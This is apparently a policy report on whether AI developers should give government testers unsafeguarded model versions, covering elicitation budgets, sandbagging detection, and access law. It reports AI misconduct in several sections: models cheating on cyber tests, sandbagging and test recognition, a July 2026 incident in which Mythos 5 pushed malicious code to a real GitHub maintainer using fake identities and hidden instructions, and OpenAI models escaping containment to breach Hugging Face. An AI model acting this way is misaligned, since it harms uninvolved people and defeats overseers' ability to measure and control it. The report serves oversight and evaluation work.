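When a model without safeguards completes a hacking exercise, testers know that it can do the exercise and that a thief with the same weights could probably repeat the result. They learn much less from a failure, because the model may have lacked the skill, run out of computing budget, needed a better tool, or held back. The score is therefore a minimum for what an attacker could do with the weights, not a maximum. This minimum is usually higher and more useful than the one set by the public product's score.

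Testers also need to check successes. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model in one analysis of its cyber tests had sometimes tried to cheat. A model that gets the answer through a shortcut outside the exercise earns a point for a skill it may not have.

### Computing budgets

Elicitation covers everything testers can change without replacing the model: its instructions and tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and any extra training. The best recent evidence is about the computing budget, which testers usually limit by capping the number of tokens (fragments of text) a model may read and write on each task.

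UK AISI and Irregular, a private testing company, raised these caps on some of their unpublished hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. At the highest cap, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is trivial for anyone able to steal a leading model.

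The institute later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, with no change to the weights. A government that saw only the first figure would think the models could handle only tasks of about two hours, when they could already do more than a full day's work.

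A token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. The institute's preliminary estimate is that, in cyber and software tests, a task that takes a human twice as long requires between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Real attacks on well-run networks are also long tasks, so a test with a small budget misses the abilities that matter most.

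The gains vary a great deal by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the institute's technical paper on the subject, compared results at the budgets testers normally use with results at much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
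| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the tests' usual budgets were already large. On the institute's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million cap, so even those scores were lower limits.

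Extra computing seems to help most when a model can find out whether its last attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker gets this feedback just by running an exploit, which either opens the system or doesn't, but someone with a biological plan would have to try it in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues found no benefit in biology from having gpt-oss answer the same question many times and choosing the most common answer. The large effects in cyber tests therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to biology without separate evidence.

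### Tools and further training

More computing can't replace a better way of organising the work. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system in which one agent studies a program for weaknesses and another tries to exploit them. Its developers compared it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on flaws taken from public records. Codex succeeded on 38.4% of first attempts with its normal budget and 45.8% with four times as much. With the same budget as AgentXploit, it reached 46.3%, while AgentXploit reached 59.3%. The developers had an interest in their own system doing well, and because they compared whole systems, the results don't show which feature made the difference. But an institute that tested only Codex would have measured a success rate 13 percentage points lower, even with the same budget as AgentXploit.

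Further training can change a score more than either of these. On 20 harmless chemistry tasks, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports average scores of 0.87 for an ordinary Llama model, 0.81 with its refusals removed, and 1.41 after fine-tuning. But extra cyber training barely improved gpt-oss, which had already had a lot of general training.

An institute can't try every combination of tools, training and budget, but it can publish how the score changed as it put in more effort. If the score was still rising when testing stopped, a better-funded attacker could probably get a higher one. If the score had levelled off across several budgets and tools, it is much closer to the highest score achievable, at least with the methods available at the time.

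### Is a helpful-only model a fair stand-in for a stolen one?

A thief would start with the weights of the released model and remove its refusals. Government testers may instead receive the developer's helpful-only model. Both models come from the same pretraining, but their later training differs, and either could be more dangerous.

The stolen copy might be weaker because removing refusals can damage a model. The damage is often small, but it depends on the method. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) measured general ability in 42 open-weight models after their refusals were removed and found average changes between a loss of 4.2 points and a gain of 0.9. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to stop refusing usually made its answers worse, while editing the weights directly left their quality nearly unchanged. These experiments used open-weight models much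 smaller than the leading closed ones, and some evidence suggests that the damage is greater in the largest models.

The helpful-only model might be the weaker one if it still refuses some requests. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, by researchers in a fellowship programme linked to Anthropic, examined helpful-only versions of three Claude models. The Sonnet 4.5 version often refused harmful requests, and the Opus 4.5 version sometimes did. The researchers also found that some base models refused harmful requests after training only on harmless mathematics conversations, so leaving out refusal training doesn't guarantee that a model will never refuse.

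The Opus 4.5 version had a less visible fault. When given simple arithmetic, a goal, and documents suggesting that a high score would get in the way of that goal, it deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5, which often recognised the situation as a test and dismissed it. This shows that training a model to comply can change more than its refusals, although the setup was artificial and the study measured behaviour without testing dangerous abilities.

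*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result from OpenAI. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave enough harmful or badly motivated answers to score 7% on a measure of misalignment, and further training on some harmless data raised the score to as much as three times that. This matters less for a capability test than for a test of what a model does unprompted. Testers who fine-tune a helpful-only model should still check that the fine-tuning hasn't changed its behaviour in ways that affect their results.

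A helpful-only model may also be an early snapshot, as it was in most of the biology tests of Mythos 5, whereas a thief would presumably take the finished weights.

No known test directly compares a developer's helpful-only model with an outsider's stripped copy of the same release. Wallace and colleagues came closest by testing gpt-oss as released, without refusals, and with extra training in dangerous subjects. But OpenAI made all three versions with its own tools, so the refusal-free version was a kind of helpful-only model. OpenAI could make a proper comparison fairly easily by running the same tests on that version and on several stripped copies of gpt-oss that others have published.

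Until someone does this, the indirect evidence suggests that a good helpful-only model is a reasonable stand-in for a stolen model whose refusals someone has removed cheaply. Removing refusals lowers scores by a few points, which is less than many of the gains from tools, training and computing power. The helpful-only score therefore understates what an attacker who also invests in those could achieve.

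Testers can catch some problems by reading records of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records from its tests, which found refusals and faults in tool use. Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot, because a wrong answer given on purpose can look like an unintentional mistake.

### Models that recognise a test or underperform

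A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests unusually often, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed errors in UK AISI's simulation. Test environments can contain many clues. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

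A model that recognises a test could score higher or lower as a result. It might attack more freely because it believes nothing is real, or it might deliberately do worse to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would matter most for theft if the model held back only when it noticed a test, because a thief using the stolen model on a real target would then get its full ability. If it held back on all dangerous tasks, the thief would have to remove the same obstacle the testers met.

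*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied how well testers can detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Most of the researchers worked at UK AISI. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Testing these models with the password showed that they still had the ability. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, had to find the ones trained to underperform.

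In the first phase, the second team judged only one of the five models correctly, even though it could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine internal calculations. It missed one underperformer and accused all three honest models of underperforming. The best disguise was training a model to imitate a weaker one, since the resulting mistakes looked natural.

#### What fine-tuning added

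In the second phase the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. For measuring danger, though, recovering a model's ability is more useful than detecting deception, because the tester needs to know what the model can do.

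Two other kinds of training, teaching the models not to refuse and training them on tasks where they weren't holding back, didn't restore their performance. The first result matters for helpful-only models because a model that no longer refuses can still hide some of its abilities. The second means that testers need a correct example of the particular task they are worried about. They can write one for a well-understood laboratory technique, but they may have nothing to train on for an attack that no human expert has managed.

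These results may overstate how well fine-tuning works. The researchers deliberately built the models to underperform, and acknowledged that a model that had come to underperform for its own reasons might be harder to correct. All the underperforming models came from one Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike a long hacking operation.

Fine-tuning is also how an attacker would improve a model. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for testing models that outsiders will be able to train further, including open-weight ones. An institute that tests without fine-tuning has to argue that an attacker's training wouldn't have changed the result, and usually has little evidence for that.

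#### What white-box access added

Taylor and colleagues used probes, simple statistical tools for detecting patterns associated with deception in a model's internal calculations. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model across many tests, where reading its answers had failed to identify it. They also falsely flagged honest models with quirks such as overusing double negatives, and the team found it hard to know which signals to trust.

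After the game, when the researchers knew the answers, they tried other internal methods, and some looked promising. Finding an unknown problem under a deadline is much harder. White-box access therefore gives testers a reason to look more closely at a suspicious score, but so far fine-tuning has been more useful for correcting such scores.

### A few days with the model

All of this takes time, and testers often have little. Charnock and colleagues write in one place that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and in another that outside testers had one week. They argue that testers with so little time are mostly limited to running tests they already have. One to three weeks is usually too short to design new tests, build tools suited to the model, or repeat tests that failed.

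The sandbagging game shows roughly how much work it takes to look for hidden underperformance. The team spent up to 160 hours on the first phase and 80 on the second, not counting preparation. For four people, that is up to a week and a half of full-time work on a single question, with models much smaller than Claude. An institute with less than a week would have to choose between looking for hidden underperformance and running its biology and cyber tests properly.

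More staff or computers can't remove the delay entirely, because testers can't fix a fault until they have seen it. If runs took as long as GPT-6 Astra's did on UK AISI's hardest cyber range, the institute could complete only three rounds in seven days, even if it ran all its attempts in parallel and fixed every fault instantly.

Someone who steals a model's weights can keep working with them indefinitely. The weights stay the same, but the tools around them improve and computing gets cheaper, so a test result that was close to the most the model could do in one year may be well below it in the next. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For a stolen or released model, a new agent system or training method could be enough to justify testing the old weights again.

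### Ordinary users of a protected service

Results from a test without safeguards can also make the public product seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 hazardous tasks without safeguards, but the public version refuses or blocks nearly all of them. Most customers could then get it to solve almost none of those tasks.

A test without safeguards doesn't measure how much a determined customer could get from the model, because that depends on the safeguards. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 5% chance of getting through. Over 50 attempts, the chance of getting through at least once is 92%, but if the developer bans the account after ten attempts, it is only 40%. The model's underlying ability is the same in all three cases. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures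 and share what works, which is one more reason to test the complete product with skilled attackers.

The score may overstate what even a thief could achieve, because test targets are often easier than real ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that one model completed the simulation The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also quotes UK AISI's caution that such evidence doesn't show how models would perform against defended company systems. A working defence team might notice an intrusion that would run to the end in an unwatched simulation. Limited elicitation, however, makes the score too low, and nobody has measured whether the two errors cancel out.

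The right version to test depends on the decision:

| Question | Version that answers it | What the result can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| What could a thief do with the weights? | The final weights without refusals or classifiers, fine-tuned on the dangerous task, with a large computing budget | Better tools and training methods developed later |
| What could people do after an open release? | The exact weights due for release, altered in ways attackers could afford, at small and large budgets | Later improvements, and alterations nobody tried |
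| What could a customer get through the service? | The complete product with classifiers and account bans on, attacked persistently | Ways past the safeguards that testers didn't find |

Tests for an open release should use small budgets as well as large ones because anyone can get the weights. McFadyen and colleagues note that results obtained with little computing help show how people with few resources could misuse a model. Fewer people can misuse a model that becomes dangerous only after a million dollars of training than one that is dangerous from the start. OpenAI accepted the general principle when it released gpt-oss, writing that tests for an open release should cover a reasonable range of feasible alterations.

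### Why safeguard testers want an unprotected version too

Testers who attack the complete product still benefit from access to a version without safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request, they can't see whether the model would have given usable instructions or a confident but wrong answer. They can estimate this by giving the same request to a helpful-only model.

Suppose that testers send 100 harmful requests and the safeguards block 90 of them. Experts then read a helpful-only model's answers to all 100 and judge that only 30 would really help an attacker. The safeguards could have stopped all 30 of those answers or as few as 20, depending on which ten requests got through, and the block rate would be 90% either way.

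*The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses a shortcut that multiplies the share of harmful requests a model complies with by its accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects. A model that complies half the time and is right 60% of the time would score 0.3. Most of the unmodified models in the paper's biology tests scored below 0.05. The shortcut, like leaving refused questions out of a score, works only if compliance is unrelated to accuracy.

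By comparing jailbroken answers with helpful-only ones, a developer can identify the attacks that preserve the model's full ability and address those first. The helpful-only answers can also show where safeguards are too strict. If a classifier keeps blocking a type of request but the helpful-only answers to it are consistently harmless, the developer can relax that rule and let legitimate researchers through.

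## What can go wrong when testers run models without safeguards

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI cyber test attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with it. The institute had switched off the models' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access. It disclosed the attacks on 4 August and said it had found no real-world harm from them.

### The incident at UK AISI

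The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts, each on a virtual machine that kept the agent away from the institute's other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, most attempts went as intended, but in 10 attempts agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's limits. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 attempts.

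Most of the actions came from one long run by Mythos 5, which XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes. The agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that the target system took software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a project that would give it a way in. It chose one that had no connection with the test and whose maintainer was a real developer. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent disguised what it had done and tried again, stopping only when it ran out of tokens.

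As part of the same effort, the agent sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left an account and instructions in public for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol made attack tools reachable from the internet. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model aimed these tools at the test's own target, and the attack failed.

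The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, with no reliable technical barrier to prevent it. Those people had not agreed to take part in a government test and did not know there was one.

The institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

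### Why the agents did it

UK AISI's description of the set-up indicates that the classifiers were off for Mythos 5 as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms this. Neither account mentions removing refusal training, so both models probably still had it. But refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and nobody had requested an attack on a stranger; the agent chose to attack as a way to finish its task.

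Classifiers might have stopped the attack. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes its usual guardrails would have blocked the behaviour in three earlier incidents involving its own models. Anthropic was judging different cases, but its conclusion is plausible here too. Switching off the classifiers removed a barrier, but it does not explain why the model attacked.

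Without internet access, none of the 19 actions could have reached an outsider. UK AISI gave the agents access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, which helps explain why the behaviour lasted for days more than why it started.

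The task was hard, and mistakes in the set-up sometimes made it harder. Some versions of the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with these faulty instructions. Near-impossible tasks may well make models more likely to break rules, but in some runs an agent exceeded its limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

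UK AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had previously been unclear that trained models needed this instruction. A later experiment suggests that it would have helped but wouldn't always have worked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, with another program simulating the internet. On long tasks a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Testers would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt or the task itself, where it might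 have had more effect.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly with about four of the edits in place, it usually answered correctly that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still went on attacking when it returned to the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, the model took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which they acknowledge is hard to verify.

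The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges with the cyber classifiers off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it stated in its reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
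| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

None of these models had cyber classifiers, so much of the difference between 60% and zero must come from the models themselves. But a low figure isn't always a sign of restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it expected or met practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have delivered one. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

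### The dispute over why newer models behaved better

UK AISI stressed that the public doesn't get models in the condition it tested. Anthropic made a similar point, noting that the model was intentionally running without cyber safeguards and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI also published its own account, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

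The point is fair for ordinary customers. It is weaker for the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5, because Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for them too, and for developers' own staff, who may work with unreleased models under looser limits. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed alongside the test conditions, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

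On 23 October, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of the incident. Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Both organisations found that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised they were being tested.

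The institute had some evidence for its doubt. In its simulated challenges, the possibility of being in a behavioural test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Anthropic models. Better training and greater suspicion of being tested could both have lowered the attack rates, and the published experiments can't separate the two effects.

Results also depend heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in UK AISI's challenges. But in an Anthropic assessment cited by eWeek, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The two tests probably used different situations and definitions. If a model acts this way in 30% of runs in any realistic scenario, testers can't rely on it to behave well.

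METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, is to review the evidence. UK AISI is giving it the transcripts.

### What UK AISI changed

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. iTnews reports that UK AISI also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

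UK AISI promised three changes before resuming the paused tests: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and a review of how it designs evaluations. The review includes checking that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that all three changes were in place and that most evaluation work could resume. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped. The pause had lasted nearly two months, although AISI continued some work, including its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra.

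Tighter network controls make tests less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up. Testers can supply approved tools in advance or simulate the outside world, but a model may notice the simulation, as Astra did. Some loss of realism seems acceptable when the alternative is an agent that could harm people outside the test. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

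Live monitoring can also fail when the monitor relies on an agent's explanations of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. A network control that blocks every address outside the test avoids this problem, because it applies whatever reasons the agent gives.

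In November, the Australian government published guidance for organisations that test AI models' cyber skills, including with safeguards reduced or disabled. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends limiting agents' permissions, issuing login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk. That warning is supported by the three samples in which Mythos 5 ignored an instruction not to attack.

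### Accidents in developers' own tests

OpenAI had a more serious accident in July while testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym with some safeguards intentionally reduced. Paubox (2026) reports that they got from an isolated research environment to the internet and identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the test. They then broke into its systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), they also compromised accounts on other online services. Unlike UK AISI's agents, which used a connection the institute had given them, OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to contain them.

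At the end of July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later raised the count to four, all in environments built by the same outside partner. It then ran a wider search, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and found no other incidents as severe.

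That partner was Irregular. OpenAI said the same kind of error had affected Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access left on by mistake led some models to take offensive action in the real world.

Testers can't rely on a model to stop when it sees signs that its targets are real. The models in Anthropic's first three incidents reacted differently to such signs. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 recognised it too, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research prototype stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

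These cases weaken the argument that developers should withhold versions without safeguards from governments for safety reasons. The companies and their private partners run far more tests on such versions than governments do, and they had accidents in the same month. Those tests would continue even if a government institute received only the public version.

### Leaks, misuse and trade secrets

A developer could have good reasons to hesitate over giving outsiders access even if the tester's network were completely sealed. A report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a British defence and security research body, examines the security of such access. It sets types of access against types of risk and proposes common access tiers and security controls. In Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, Louise Marie Hurel, one of the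 report's three authors, lists leaks of intellectual property, tampering with or theft of the model, and exploitation by state-sponsored attackers. She describes these risks as poorly mapped. Google supported the report and has an interest in how much access outsiders receive, but the risks are real regardless of who funded the study.

#### Leaks

The damage a leak could do depends on what the tester holds. If an institute uses a helpful-only model through an interface, an intruder who steals the institute's login details can misuse the model until the developer notices and cuts off access. If the institute holds a copy of the weights, an intruder could take them, and the developer would have no way to get them back.

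The risk of theft is a strong argument for keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers and giving testers a secure interface with short-lived login details. Testers can run most capability evaluations that way. Foreign intelligence services would still pose a risk, because an institute that tests several companies' models would be an attractive target.

#### Misuse by an insider

A member of the tester's staff could use a helpful-only model to plan a crime without being refused or having their account banned. Security vetting and limiting access to the few people who need it both make this less likely. A complete log of prompts and answers would help investigators afterwards.

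Logs are less useful for spotting misuse as it happens, because a biology tester's legitimate work is to ask for dangerous information. Reviewers would have to compare each request with the approved test plan, and read the logs in time to stop any misuse. UK AISI had transcripts of its agents' behaviour in July, but nobody was checking them while the agents attacked outsiders.

#### Secrets on both sides

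Testers may learn how a company's classifiers work, where a model is weak and when the company plans to release it, all of which would be useful to a competitor. The usual protections are confidentiality agreements and rules on what testers may publish and on taking jobs with competitors.

Government testers may need to ask classified questions about weapons, and if they use a developer's ordinary interface, the developer's computers have to process those questions. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working in March with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

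Classified facilities, which CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow for, can protect both sides' secrets, but they keep results from the public. If a facility has no connection to the developer's servers, the model's weights must also be stored inside it, which gives thieves another target.

#### Staff time

A small developer might struggle to give several governments the daily contact and special configurations that Anthropic and OpenAI provided in 2025. But supplying the model itself may be a small part of the work if the developer already has a helpful-only version for its own tests. One institute could also share its results with another so that the developer doesn't have to support the same test twice.

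#### National interests

Access can also depend on politics. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the US had access. When Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models on 22 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them abroad until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 12 October the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). None of these reports says that Anthropic withheld access because of the July incident, though the incident would have been an obvious reason to be more careful with the institute.

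### Refusing access or setting conditions

The July accidents are mainly an argument against careless testing. Blocking outside connections would have protected the GitHub maintainer whether or not Mythos 5 had its classifiers, and the institute could still have measured the model's full ability in a closed range. Theft and insider misuse are a more direct argument against access, but mostly against particular kinds of access, such as giving testers a copy of the weights when an interface would be enough. They don't justify giving a competent institute only the version that customers use.

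Each additional tester is another place where something can go wrong, so a developer can reasonably set conditions before it switches off any safeguards. It could require a restricted network, live monitoring, vetted staff and a tested way to shut everything down. UK AISI's July test had an open network and no live monitoring. AISI described its configuration choices as common practice in the field, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have had good reason to insist on different ones.

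## What obliges developers to give this access

No law now in force in the US or UK appears to require developers to give a government institute a version of a model without safeguards, or any version before release. Companies give this access under voluntary agreements and can stop at any time. Several bills in Congress would require developers to let outsiders examine a model, but the published descriptions don't make clear which version they would receive.

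### Agreements and guidance

CAISI's first agreements, from August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after their release. A company could satisfy that wording by supplying the public version a few days early. NIST said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply models with fewer safeguards, but it didn't cite a clause requiring them to.

UK AISI is in the same position. Charnock and colleagues note that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, also include outside evaluations, but no regulator enforces the commitments.

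NIST has drafted guidance, known as AI 800-1, for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models. The second draft, from January 2025, covers model theft as well as misuse by customers. The guidance is voluntary, so developers could decline to let outsiders test a version without safeguards even if the guidance clearly recommended it.

A private standard called AEF-1 is more directly relevant. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". If testers want to know what a model can do and the model refuses half their tasks, ordinary access is arguably not sufficient. But the standard binds only those who adopt it.

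### The White House framework

The US government's main plan for testing models before release comes from the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models may then give the government early access for up to 30 days, but they don't have to.

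NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the operative words as "access to covered frontier models", subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. That phrase doesn't specify whether the models are to be provided with or without safeguards. This could affect which models the framework covers, because a model that refuses hacking tasks could score below the threshold even if its weights would be very useful to a thief.

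NTD describes the 30 days as coming before a full public release, while MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes them as coming before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". If MeriTalk's account is right, US agencies could see a model before any other outside tester. MeriTalk also reports that the order expressly rules out using the framework to require a licence or prior approval for new models.

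The White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments, which would leave out biology, the field where refusals interfere most with testing. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework. Until it does, nobody outside government and the companies can check whether the framework mentions safeguards.

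The administration has since moved slightly towards mandatory rules. Its new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This requirement doesn't give testers access to models before release.

### The EU's "appropriate" access

The EU published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues say this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but none of these phrases specifies whether a developer should switch off a classifier.

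Charnock and colleagues matched the three phrases to their three access levels. Even the lowest level includes helpful-only versions and the ability to turn the classifiers on or off, so on their reading a company that offers only the public version falls short of best practice. A company could argue that "best practice" means the better end of what companies already do. That standard would be less demanding, since outside evaluators often get limited access, according to the same researchers.

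For models already on the market, the code calls for signatories to give independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. This is the clearest wording on the subject in any of these documents, but it applies to monitoring after release, when a test can no longer inform the decision to launch.

The AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. UK AISI and CAISI can't use that power.

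### State laws

New York has started its own testing programme but has no right to see unreleased models. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in November 2026 at a research centre at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from a $500 million public-private partnership. They can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they have no access to the leading companies' helpful-only models.

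New York's RAISE Act won't require developers to give this access. From January 2027, it will require large developers to register, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law on leading models, in force since January 2026, also relies on disclosure. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but a company could comply by truthfully reporting that it involved none.

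### Bills in Congress

Two approaches are competing in Congress. One would make developers hire licensed private auditors, and the other would send models to a government agency.

The first began in June 2026 as a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that its main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also write CAISI into law and have it certify "independent verification organizations" to audit the companies. According to the lawmakers' summary, these auditors would get "sufficient access".

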